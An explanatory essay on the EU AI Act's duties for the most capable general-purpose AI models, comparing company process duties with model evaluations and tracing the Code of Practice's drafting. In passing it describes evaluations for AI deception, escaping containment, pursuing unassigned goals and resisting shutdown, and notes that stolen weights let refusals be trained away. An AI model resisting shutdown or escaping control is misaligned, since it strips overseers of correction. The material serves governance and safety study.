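# The EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose AI models: company duties combined with model evaluations

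## Regulating the company or testing the model

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Most of it follows the pattern of European product-safety law. It bans some practices, sorts other AI systems by their intended use, and puts heavier duties on the riskier uses. That pattern works poorly for a model with no particular intended use. As Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt recount in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose AI models later in the negotiations. These models can competently do many distinct tasks, and companies can build them into many products. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples.

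The strictest of these rules cover models with systemic risk. Under the EU AI Act, that risk comes from "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to, for example, public health, security or fundamental rights. Because capabilities are hard to observe directly, the law also uses the amount of computation used to train the model as a proxy, with a threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This proxy is based on the assumption that the models needing the most computation are the most likely to pose systemic risks (Christoph, 2026, *The EU’s Real AI Leverage*). The duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a model (or has another firm develop it) and places it on the EU market, wherever it is based.

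The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these providers. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Office gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the Code) details how providers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter commits them to write a framework for managing risk, evaluate models before release, produce a report on each model and report serious incidents.

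Article 55 of the Act requires providers both to meet process duties and to evaluate their models. A process duty is a legal duty on how the company organises itself, such as managing risk, assigning responsibility, keeping documents and reporting what goes wrong. A model evaluation is a test or other study of the model itself, meant to show what it can do or tends to do. An inspector could check a process duty by reading files and interviewing staff, but an evaluation needs the model, and its result should not depend on who built the model. Christoph describes the two kinds of duty as a single pipeline, in which evaluations produce claims about risk, documents let outsiders check those claims, and incident reports show where the evaluations and documents fell short.

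People who want AI regulated disagree about which part of that pipeline should carry the weight.

### Rules on means, outcomes and management

Regulators in other fields have faced a similar choice for decades. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a company's work at which they apply. Rules on means apply while the company acts and prescribe equipment or steps, such as a certain valve in a chemical plant. Rules on outcomes set a result, such as a limit on workers' exposure to a hazardous chemical, and leave the method to the company. Rules on management apply at the planning stage and require the company to work out for itself how it will serve a public goal.

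American food safety regulation shows how a rule on management works in practice. Inspectors used to check carcasses by looking at and smelling them, a method known as "poke and sniff" that is poor at finding microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture issued rules that made meat and poultry plants do much of the work themselves. A plant has to chart every step of its processing, find the points at which it can control a hazard, set its own limit for each point, monitor the limits, and write down what it will do if it breaches one. The plant doesn't need advance approval for its plan, but inspectors can read the plan and the records and take their own samples.

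The process duties in the EU's rules are clearly rules on management, but evaluations are harder to classify. Coglianese and Lazer count a product rule as a rule on outcomes when the product has to pass a safety test. An AI law of that type would set a test and a passing score, and keep any model that failed off the market. The AI Act sets no passing score. It requires providers to run evaluations, document them and use them to manage risk, so the duty looks more like the hazard analysis in a meat plant than a crash test for cars. A test score is also only a proxy for the outcome people care about. For example, a model's score on a virology exam does not measure whether someone will use the model to start an outbreak.

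Coglianese and Lazer favour rules on outcomes when the government can measure the outcome cheaply, and rules on means when companies are similar and their technology is stable. The case for rules on management is strongest when the government can neither measure outcomes well nor rely on stable technology, because companies know much more than the government does about how their actions lead to harm.

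Frontier AI, the most advanced models at any given time, looks like that last case today. Few companies build these models, but their methods change within months, and researchers still disagree about how to measure whether a model is dangerous. If the tests become good enough, the same reasoning begins to favour rules on outcomes. Much of the dispute is therefore about an empirical question, how much a test can measure.

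Under rules on management, Coglianese and Nash write in *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, the government acts as a "meta-regulator" that oversees whether companies regulate themselves adequately. Coglianese and Lazer warn that the benefits of such rules are only potential. If the regulator can't get companies to take the public goal seriously in their plans, and then to carry the plans out, the rules may produce little more than paperwork.

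### The case for testing the model

Two proposals from before the current generation of models show process evidence at its best. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposes an internal audit that a team of employees carries out before a product launches. The auditors set the scope, with an ethical review and a social impact assessment; map who is involved in the product; collect the documents; run tests; and then compare the results with the company's declared principles. The paper applies the audit to two projects at an invented consultancy, a photo booth that detects smiles and a tool that screens for child abuse. The photo booth can go ahead after some changes, but the screening tool might have to be abandoned.

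*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a one- or two-page record called a model card. The card lists the model's intended uses, the uses it does not suit, and its test results for different groups of people, divided by age, sex or skin type, for example. The paper includes sample cards for a smile detector and a detector of toxic comments.

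The audit and the model card both include tests, and Raji and colleagues even have auditors feed the system inputs chosen to make it fail. But the audit tests a system against the company's own principles, and the model card tests it against its intended use, which limits what they can show about a highly capable model. Unlike a smile detector, which does harm by misreading a face, a general-purpose model can do harm by working very well for someone who wants to break into a hospital's network. A company could complete both the audit and the model card conscientiously without learning whether its model can do that.

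*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) explains why a developer might not know what its model can do. The researchers, who came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research centres, observe that general-purpose models acquire capabilities in training that their developers neither sought nor foresaw. Some of these remain undiscovered after release. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps significantly improved its performance. A developer can document only the capabilities it knows about, so someone has to test the model to find the others.

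They want evaluations to assess both a model's capability and its propensity. Capability is what a model can do when pushed, and their list of dangerous capabilities includes cyber-attack, deception, help with acquiring weapons, and breaking out of the computer system that contains the model. Propensity is what a model tends to do unprompted, such as pursuing goals that nobody gave it or resisting shutdown. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) similarly distinguishes between a model's dangerous capabilities and how controllable it is.

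Results about capability and results about propensity support different conclusions. Shevlane and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, *assuming* that someone misuses it or that its goals depart from those its developer intended. The developer's good character therefore does not affect this judgement. Evidence about propensity can then justify a lower estimate of the risk, but it is much harder to get. If a model says, when asked, that it has no objection to being shut down, testers learn very little about what it would do with a real chance to prevent it. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The distinction roughly matches this definition, since capability mostly affects how severe the harm could be, while propensity and the safeguards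 around the model mostly affect how probable it is.

In the scheme that Shevlane and colleagues propose, worrying test results can delay or pause a training run, rule out or restrict a release, and lead to tighter security. The strongest argument for testing is that, without results from the model, each of these decisions rests on the company's opinion of its own work.

Shevlane and colleagues cite both earlier proposals as work to build on. They call evaluation necessary but not sufficient, to be combined with "a wider organisational dedication to safety". Their argument seems to imply that evidence about a developer's processes shows whether the developer is careful but leaves open whether its model is dangerous, though they do not state this themselves.

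### The case for governing the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should regulate large AI developers, for example any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. Part of their argument is that training computation is a poor trigger for regulation. Their example is SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. That same month, OpenAI released o1, a model that improved its answers by using more computation on each question, and a smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but the bill almost certainly would not have covered it. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is lower, but it is also based on training computation.

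Their other argument concerns what the rules should require, and it challenges testing more seriously. "There is no such thing as a safe model per se," they write. A model's danger depends on the software around it, the computing power behind it, the monitoring of its use, and the other models it works with. A developer might have a very able autonomous agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology, and a much weaker model that has such knowledge. Each might pass its own evaluation, but the two together could be a serious risk. No evaluation of a model would reveal that a foreign state had stolen a secret training method, or that the company had quietly abolished the committee that was supposed to stop a bad release.

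They compare AI with banking and medicines. A pill doesn't usually become riskier because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, so it makes sense to approve drugs one at a time. A failure in a bank's internal processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight, so American law regulates many financial firms as whole companies. A model that hundreds of millions of people reach through its developer's servers is much more like the bank's product. Gardhouse and colleagues make a related criticism based on their study of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. They think "artifact-centric" governance, which is built around discrete models or systems, will probably miss risks that arise once agents are working in real settings.

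Ball and Ramakrishnan also observe that the public relies on developers for its knowledge of what frontier models can do. They find this reliance disturbing and expect it to last, even with strong regulation and many more independent auditors. Although they don't take the point this far, it also supports an objection to the advocates of testing. The company generally chooses the tests, decides how hard to push the model, reads the results and decides whether to release it, so a test result is a product of the company's process and about as trustworthy as that process. Shevlane and colleagues come close to conceding this when they write that nothing can substitute for internal evaluation, since the developer's own researchers know the model best and have the deepest access to it.

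That is a good argument for governing the company, but a weaker one for trusting a company because it has all its procedures in place. Raji and colleagues admit that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit, and that an audit can turn into reputation management. Companies can also rewrite rules that they set for themselves. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the US advocacy group ARI claims that all three leading developers have retreated from their own safety promises or found ways round them within the past two years. ARI has an interest in making this accusation because it is campaigning for binding federal rules, but the accusation describes exactly the failure that Coglianese and Lazer warned of.

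The two camps are closer than they first appear. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave the content of the rules open, from simple disclosure up to the supervision that nuclear plants face, and they accept that some requirements will concern the properties of models. Shevlane and colleagues want a responsible organisation as well as tests. The camps still disagree about whether a test result can override the decision of a company that has followed all its procedures, or is one more input for the company to weigh. Lawmakers have not settled this either. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compares frameworks including American state laws and the EU's Code, and finds that they share elements such as risk assessment and transparency but differ on what to govern.

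The EU's answer is a mixture. A property of the model brings the strictest duties into play, the duties bind the company, and one of them is to test the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a design of this general shape, with a trigger based on the model and duties that cover the developer's risky activities. They think it could be a sensible intermediate step, though it keeps the drawbacks of its trigger. (They themselves class the AI Act as regulation of uses, which suits its rules on high-risk systems much better than its rules on general-purpose models.)

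### Three questions to ask of each duty

A duty can apply to the company, as when a provider has to make a named manager responsible for risk, or to the model's behaviour, as a required passing score would. It can also connect the two by requiring the company to act on what its tests find. This last requirement is easy to leave out. For example, a Massachusetts law that Coglianese and Lazer describe requires companies that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to draw up plans for using less, but does not require them to follow the plans.

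A complete risk file shows that people considered the risks they had identified, but they may have missed others. If a model designs a working cyber-attack in a test, the result shows that it has the capability. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it lacks the capability, because the testers may not have pushed hard enough. An incident report is good evidence that something went wrong, but it arrives after the harm.

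A provider can have every document in order and still find, in the last evaluation before release, that its model gives real help with a biological weapon. If the law regulates only how the company manages risk, the provider has done its duty once it has considered the result and recorded its reasons for going ahead. The American meat rules are stricter, because a plant that ships contaminated food is in violation however good its plan. The opposite problem arises when a careless company reports clean results. The regulator then has to decide how far to believe them, and it may have no way to check without access to the model.

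## Article 55 of the AI Act: four duties for the most capable models

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose models. Those rules came from the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, and the European Parliament. The two institutions then had to agree on the law.

The Council adopted its negotiating position first, in December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. That position would have extended some of the requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose systems that customers might put to a high-risk use, and left the Commission to work out the details. Parliament's position, adopted in June 2023, would have required developers of "foundation models" to reduce foreseeable risks and check their models by methods such as evaluation with independent experts, whatever the models were used for. In November 2023 France, Germany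 and Italy resisted binding rules of this kind and suggested codes of conduct instead.

The compromise of the following month has two tiers, and the lower one is mostly paperwork. The European Commission's *Article 53*, an official copy of the provision, lists technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The technical documentation must include the results of the model's evaluation, but Article 53 doesn't require a particular test. Providers that publish a model under a free licence are exempt from the first two duties unless the model has systemic risk, in which case Article 55 also applies.

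### What the four duties bind

*Article 55*, in an annotated copy published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, first requires providers to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include documented adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harmful things. Because the state of the art changes, tests that satisfied this duty in 2025 may fall short in 2026. Requiring standardised tests may also conflict with requiring state-of-the-art ones, because the best test for a dangerous capability may be one that a single laboratory devised last month, while a widely used test may be too easy to tell new models apart.

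This duty requires the company to test its model and keep a record of the tests. The Act sets no passing score, so a bad result does not breach the duty as long as the tests were good and the record is complete.

The article's next point requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", including their sources, whether the risks come from the model's development, release or use. If an evaluation shows that a model gives real help with a biological weapon, the provider therefore can't just record its reasons and go ahead, but must also mitigate the risk.

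Article 55 does not say how far a provider must reduce a risk or which measures it must use, so test results only loosely constrain the decision to release a model. A provider might add a filter that blocks the most obvious questions about pathogens, call the risk mitigated and release the model. The AI Office could object that the filter is inadequate, but it would have to rely on very general wording. The Code narrows this gap by having signatories define in advance which risks they will accept.

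The duty to assess risks governs a process inside the company, while the duty to mitigate them requires changes to the model or the things around it, such as training it to refuse certain requests or restricting who can use it. In the recitals of the Code's safety chapter, printed in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories recognise that they should also consider the software into which others may build the model and the computing power available when it runs, as far as they can reasonably foresee these. This partly answers Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection that no model is safe or dangerous in isolation.

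Article 55 lists evaluation in its own point, so a provider can't skip it by arguing that it already understands its risks. The European Commission's overview for providers, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, lists the duties of this tier as notification, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity, with no separate entry for evaluation. Perhaps the Commission was only saving space, but the list could be read to mean that testing is just one technique of risk management, a reading the article doesn't support.

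Incident reporting is a duty on the organisation. The provider must track and document serious incidents, and report the relevant information and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay" (and to national authorities where appropriate). This requires people who receive complaints, logs that are kept long enough, and someone with the authority to file a report. The Code's recitals note that information about the events leading up to an incident is often scattered, and that a company may have lost or overwritten it by the time it learns what happened. Signatories therefore have to set up their record-keeping beforehand. The model's behaviour matters here mainly because it can trigger the duty to report. If a provider notices a dangerous tendency that has not yet hurt anyone, it seems not to have to report it under this point, though it would have to address the tendency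 as a risk.

The remaining duty is to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. It also binds the organisation, since it concerns data centres, passwords and employees' access. It protects the model from outsiders and would apply equally to harmless and dangerous models. But the other safeguards depend on it, because someone who steals the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can run a copy without the developer's filters and can often train away its refusals.

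None of the four duties sets a limit on capability, though the Commission has separate powers to restrict a model.

### How a model enters the tier

According to the European Commission's official copy of *Article 51*, a model falls under these duties in either of two cases. The first is that it has high-impact capabilities, which the provider or the Commission should judge with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. The second is that the Commission decides it has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after a warning from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. A model that passes the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations with decimal numbers) is only presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

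A provider can try to rebut the presumption. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, the provider has to show from the model's capabilities that the model does not present a systemic risk. The provider would normally use evaluations to show this, which gives it a reason to put little effort into elicitation (drawing out everything the model can do), since a model that looks weaker makes the argument easier. The Commission can reject the argument, and leading developers have commercial reasons not to call their models mediocre. Weak elicitation is probably a greater danger with companies just behind the frontier.

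For models below the threshold, the Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* lists them as the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the computation used in training, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, and its reach. Popularity can help put a model in the strictest tier, because the annex presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

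Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute condition or learning that it will. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that, under the recitals, providers are expected to know this before development ends, because training on such a scale takes considerable planning. The Code requires signatories to confirm their risk management framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. A company's duties can therefore start before there is a finished model to test.

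The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company that adapts someone else's model becomes its provider only in exceptional cases. It also says that the rules cover models that aren't sold to the public if the provider uses them in internal processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

### Counting the operations

A common approximation for the computation in training is

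C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of words it trains on. For each token, running the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

Meta released the Llama 3.1 models in July 2024. The largest has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

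6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is nearly four times the threshold. The 70-billion-parameter version, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, comes to 6.3 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold. A model trained on as much data as the larger version would reach the threshold at about 107 billion parameters.

Training compute can understate a model's capability. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for any one token, so only those count in the formula. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the result is 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the threshold, but DeepSeek reported results comparable to those of the leading closed models of the time. To bring such a model into the tier, the Commission would probably have to rely on capability or on Annex XIII.

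The formula also covers only the main training run, whereas the Act's threshold applies to cumulative computation. Under the recitals, this includes fine-tuning and the production of artificial training data. A provider whose estimate is 9 × 10²⁴ might well be over the threshold once it adds these. The extra computation that models such as o1 use to answer each question does not count towards the threshold.

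### A fixed number and a moving frontier

The European Commission wrote in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter say they drafted it assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, in a statement that the Future of Life Institute reprints with the chapter. Their examples of covered models in July 2025 were OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

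The chairs worried that the threshold would stop matching that assumption. The Act's definition is relative to the most advanced models, but the threshold is fixed at 10²⁵. As computing gets cheaper, more models that are far from the frontier pass it. They cited estimates of hundreds of such models within a few years. They asked the Commission to use the tools it already had: raise the threshold, set up a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption, explore thresholds that reflect capability, and announce that it would apply the duties only to risks specific to the frontier.

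The chairs are surely right about the wording of the Act. They also have a practical point, because duties written for a dozen large developers would otherwise fall on much smaller ones, and the AI Office would have to spread its staff over all of them. The case for raising the threshold is less clear on safety grounds, because a model that can help someone break into a power company's network does not lose that ability when a better model comes out. The Commission's 2024 explanation does contain an answer, because the Commission expects the set of covered models to change with "potential societal adaptation" as well as with the state of the art. Power companies, for example, may have fixed the weaknesses that last year's models could find. But this needs to be checked for each capability, and a higher compute threshold would release older models from the tier whether or not anyone had adapted.

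The Commission can change the threshold without a new law by adopting a delegated act, which fills in or updates details of existing legislation. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), published by the news service MLex, reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plans in September 2025. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to lighten the burden on their companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the Code's chairs, also supported a revision.

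Little has changed since then. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an internal note in which the Commission listed a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for the year and moved work on the criteria for systemic risk down the list. The DeepSeek example suggests that the criteria needed work at least as much as the threshold did. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models were about to pass the threshold and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. In May, the Commission's overview for providers described the threshold as "currently under review". It is still 10²⁵ in the consolidated text of the Act of 27 July 2026.

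### What the Code is worth in law

Signing the Code does not give a provider a "presumption of conformity", though many commentators write that it does. The mistake is understandable, because much of EU product law works that way. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pattern. The law sets general requirements, and European standards bodies, working with experts from industry, turn them into detailed harmonised standards. If a company follows such a standard, the authorities presume that it has met the requirements and have to show otherwise if they disagree.

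Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), only harmonised standards give providers a presumption of conformity, and only for the duties those standards cover. Until a standard is published, providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance, but this is weaker than a presumption. A provider that uses neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission. The Code's statement of objectives likewise includes the caveat that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

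Lawmakers confirmed this point in 2026 in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the AI Act. Recital 41 of the text Parliament adopted in June, which appears in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect, and in particular do not grant a presumption of conformity". Recitals are not binding, but they guide interpretation, and this one is consistent with the articles.

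The Omnibus also rewrote Article 56(6), removing the Commission's power to approve a code by an implementing act, a formal legal measure. Such approval would have given the code "general validity within the EU", in the Commission's words when explaining a separate code on labelling AI-generated content. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, taking the fullest account of the opinion of the AI Board (a body of member-state representatives), and publishes the result. Articles 53 and 55 still refer to an "approved" code, which looks like a leftover. Recital 41 addresses this by allowing providers to rely on codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate, though it cites Article 54(2) where it almost certainly means 55(2).

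The Commission and the member states have confirmed that the Code is adequate. That judgement covers the Code's text, not whether a particular signatory has done what it promised.

Signing still has practical value because a signatory knows in advance what sort of evidence the AI Office expects, while a provider outside the Code has to build its own case. But the AI Office can still find that a signatory breached the duty to evaluate if its testers made only a feeble attempt to draw out the model's abilities, even if it adopted every procedure in the Code. A signatory that departs from the Code has not automatically broken the law, because it may be able to meet Article 55 in another way. The missing presumption matters a good deal to the dispute between regulating companies and testing models, because with it, a full set of procedures would have shifted the burden of proof onto the regulator.

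### When the duties apply

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Articles 53 and 55 apply to models newly placed on the market |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office can enforce these duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Providers must have brought models from before 2 August 2025 into compliance |

The duties applied to new models from August 2025, but enforcement began only in August 2026. A provider that released a model in December 2025 without evaluating it was breaking the law, although the AI Office could not yet fine it. News reports sometimes confused the two dates. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), for example, said that companies such as Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Mistral had until August 2026 to comply.

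The last date comes from Article 111(3), a transitional rule for older models. Llama 3.1, for example, is well over the compute threshold, but Meta has until August 2027 to make it comply. The exception matters less over time because developers replace their leading models quickly.

The Omnibus, published as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not change this timetable or the wording of Articles 51 to 55. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and is best known for postponing the duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. Apart from the change to Article 56, its main effect for general-purpose models was to give the AI Office sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for supervising AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.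 The same supervisor can now examine both the model and the product built on it.

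## The drafting of the Code of Practice and the choice of risks

Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks but doesn't list them. Someone had to choose the risks before companies could test their models for them, and the Act left most of that choice to the Code.

The AI Office started work on the Code with an online meeting on 30 September 2024. The European Commission (2024), in *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, counted nearly 1,000 participants, including model developers, companies that build on their models, campaigners and academics. The Code was drafted by 13 independent experts, whom the AI Office had appointed as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. They were not allowed to have financial interests in the outcome.

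Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert led the group on transparency and copyright. The other three groups wrote the safety chapter. Matthias Samwald's group dealt with assessing risk, Yoshua Bengio's with technical ways of reducing it, and the group under Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, with governance inside the company. Testing and company governance therefore had separate groups, but the nine chairs and vice-chairs of these three groups all put their names to one chapter. Two of them, Bengio and Markus Anderljung, had also co-written a 2023 paper with Shevlane and others that argued for testing models for dangerous capabilities.

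### Three drafts and a late final text

The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. It drew on 427 responses to a public consultation and on a workshop with model developers. Participants sent 354 written comments on it. The second draft followed on 19 December and received 336 comments. The third came out in March 2025.

Throughout the drafting, the European Commission invited developers to their own workshops with the chairs. These were held under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The AI Office promised minutes to everyone in the wider process, but only high-level ones, so a campaigner could learn what was discussed but not which company had asked for what.

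The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2025), dropped the second draft's key performance indicators, which are metrics, often numerical, that let an outsider check whether a company is meeting a commitment. The drafters sharpened the reporting duties instead and told readers not to expect such indicators in the final text. They gave no explicit reason, but their drafting principles warn against unnecessary proxy metrics, because measures should be hard to circumvent. If an indicator counted the tests a company runs, for example, the company could run many trivial ones. Without indicators, the AI Office has to read a company's account of itself and judge whether it is good enough, which takes more staff and expertise than checking a number.

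The third draft had 16 commitments for providers of models with systemic risk, and the final text has ten. At least part of the reduction comes from merging commitments, so the number is a poor guide to how much the Code demands. For example, assessing risk throughout a model's life was a separate commitment in the third draft but became a measure under the commitment to have a safety framework. Signatories must still run lighter tests at set points during development and a full assessment before release.

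The Act called for a finished Code by 2 May 2025. The Commission published it on 10 July (Jackson 2025, *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook*). Companies then had about three weeks before the duties began to apply to new models.

### What industry and civil society got

The main dispute was over the meaning of "systemic risk". *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes one side as wanting to focus on extreme dangers to society or human survival. The other side wanted equal concern for harms such as violations of fundamental rights, which may be more likely today and may affect many vulnerable people. Including those harms would also have made compliance costs less certain, which gave providers a reason to prefer a short list of risks.

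ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* gives the view of a civil society participant. Catelijne Muller, president of the Dutch organisation, presented its proposals to the working groups. Earlier drafts of the Code had separated "Selected" systemic risks from "Other" ones, and ALLAI complained that this made fundamental rights secondary. The final text removed the distinction. It also removed an "unacceptable risk" threshold, under which intervention would have been recommended only if a company expected its model to reach that level and had no effective safeguards. ALLAI thought this threshold was far too high.

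The Code does not meet ALLAI's largest demand. ALLAI argues that no systemic risk is acceptable, and that commercial companies should certainly not decide which risks are, but the Code lets each signatory define its own risk tiers and its own criteria for accepting a risk. ALLAI's position is difficult to apply literally, because no provider can reduce the risk from a highly capable model to zero, and a strict reading would keep every such model off the market. Its argument against letting companies decide is much stronger, because a regulator could set the acceptable level of risk, as regulators do for pollutants in drinking water. The Code doesn't provide for this.

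ALLAI also says that the Code largely writes down what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already doing under their own safety policies, and it blames the closed workshops with providers near the end of the drafting. The description is broadly right, since a company that already had such a policy would find the Code's structure familiar. It is less certain that the workshops were the cause. The Code asks for state-of-the-art risk management, and these companies had written much of the existing practice, so the drafters might have borrowed from it even without meeting them. In March 2025 the European Commission (2025) said that the chairs planned to invite civil society organisations to further discussions as well. ALLAI's complaint is about how much each group's contribution counted, which can't be determined from minutes without names.

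### Four fixed risks and an open search

In the final chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, combine a fixed list with an open search. Every signatory must assess the four risks on the fixed list, whatever it thinks of its own model:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The model could make it much easier for someone to develop or use such weapons, or could make an attack much worse.
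- Loss of control. People could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence. The model could enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation. The model could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

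For the open search, a signatory lists other risks that its model might pose. It has to consider five types of harm: harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The chapter's many examples include discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to public mental health, concentration of power and sexual images made without consent. The signatory then looks at the nature and sources of each risk and decides which ones are systemic. It writes scenarios for those and analyses them through the same steps as the four fixed risks, including model evaluations.

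A risk counts as systemic if it meets three criteria from the Act's definition. It must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through products built on the model. Six further characteristics count towards a finding of systemic risk, including whether the harm is fast, hard to reverse or likely to set off other harms.

Suppose thousands of employers use a model to rank job applicants, and it marks down those with foreign names. The chapter includes discrimination among its examples and "discriminatory bias" among its sources of risk, and the harm could spread at scale. But the provider might observe that a much weaker model from three years earlier had the same bias, conclude that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities, and take it off its list. The Code would then not require the provider to evaluate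 it. A provider that reasoned the same way about biological weapons would still have to run the tests, because that risk is on the fixed list.

### The objection about fundamental rights

Hacker and colleagues call this a significant gap. They argue that large-scale discrimination and the systematic production of false information could threaten society and democratic institutions as seriously as the four fixed risks. Those risks are mostly the traditional concerns of AI safety, and they cover rights only to a limited extent, under harmful manipulation. Hacker and colleagues acknowledge the open search for other risks but doubt that providers and the AI Office will use it much for discrimination or false information.

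ALLAI reads the same text more favourably, as making fundamental rights part of identifying and assessing systemic risk. Its approval carries some weight because it had criticised the drafts on this point for months, but it seems to overrate the change. The distinction between "Selected" and "Other" risks partly remains without the labels, because four risks are compulsory and a company can leave out the rest by giving reasons.

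A defender of the drafters has three better arguments. The fixed list is a minimum, and the third draft stated plainly that a gap in the Code does not absolve a provider of its duty to assess systemic risks. Other EU laws also deal with discrimination and privacy, and the chapter's recitals describe it as complemented by them. The AI Act's own rules on high-risk systems cover tools for hiring, for example. (Those rules are a poor substitute for now, because the Digital Omnibus has postponed them to December 2027.)

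The remaining argument is that the Act tied the drafters' hands by limiting systemic risk to what is "specific" to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues examine three readings of that word:

1. A whole category of harm must be unique to the most advanced models. This would leave out almost everything, because older models can also assist with cyber-attacks or disinformation.
2. The level of risk must be significantly higher with the most advanced models than with others. Help with biological weapons qualifies if a new model gives an attacker much more help than an old one did.
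3. The capability behind the risk must merely be present in the most advanced models, even if older ones share it. Writing text would be enough, so discrimination and false information could qualify.

They prefer the third reading but conclude that the second prevails, partly because the Commission's guidelines support it. Under the second reading, a harm that older and newer models cause to about the same degree isn't systemic, however large it is. They regard this as a mistake in the Act, so they direct much of their criticism at lawmakers rather than at the 13 experts.

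Still, the drafters had more freedom than this defence allows. The Code cites recital 110 of the Act as a basis for its fixed list, and that recital names harmful bias and discrimination, and harm to privacy, alongside weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control. The Act's text would have supported including discrimination, but the drafters chose to leave it off the list, probably as a compromise.

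### Whether the tests chose the risks

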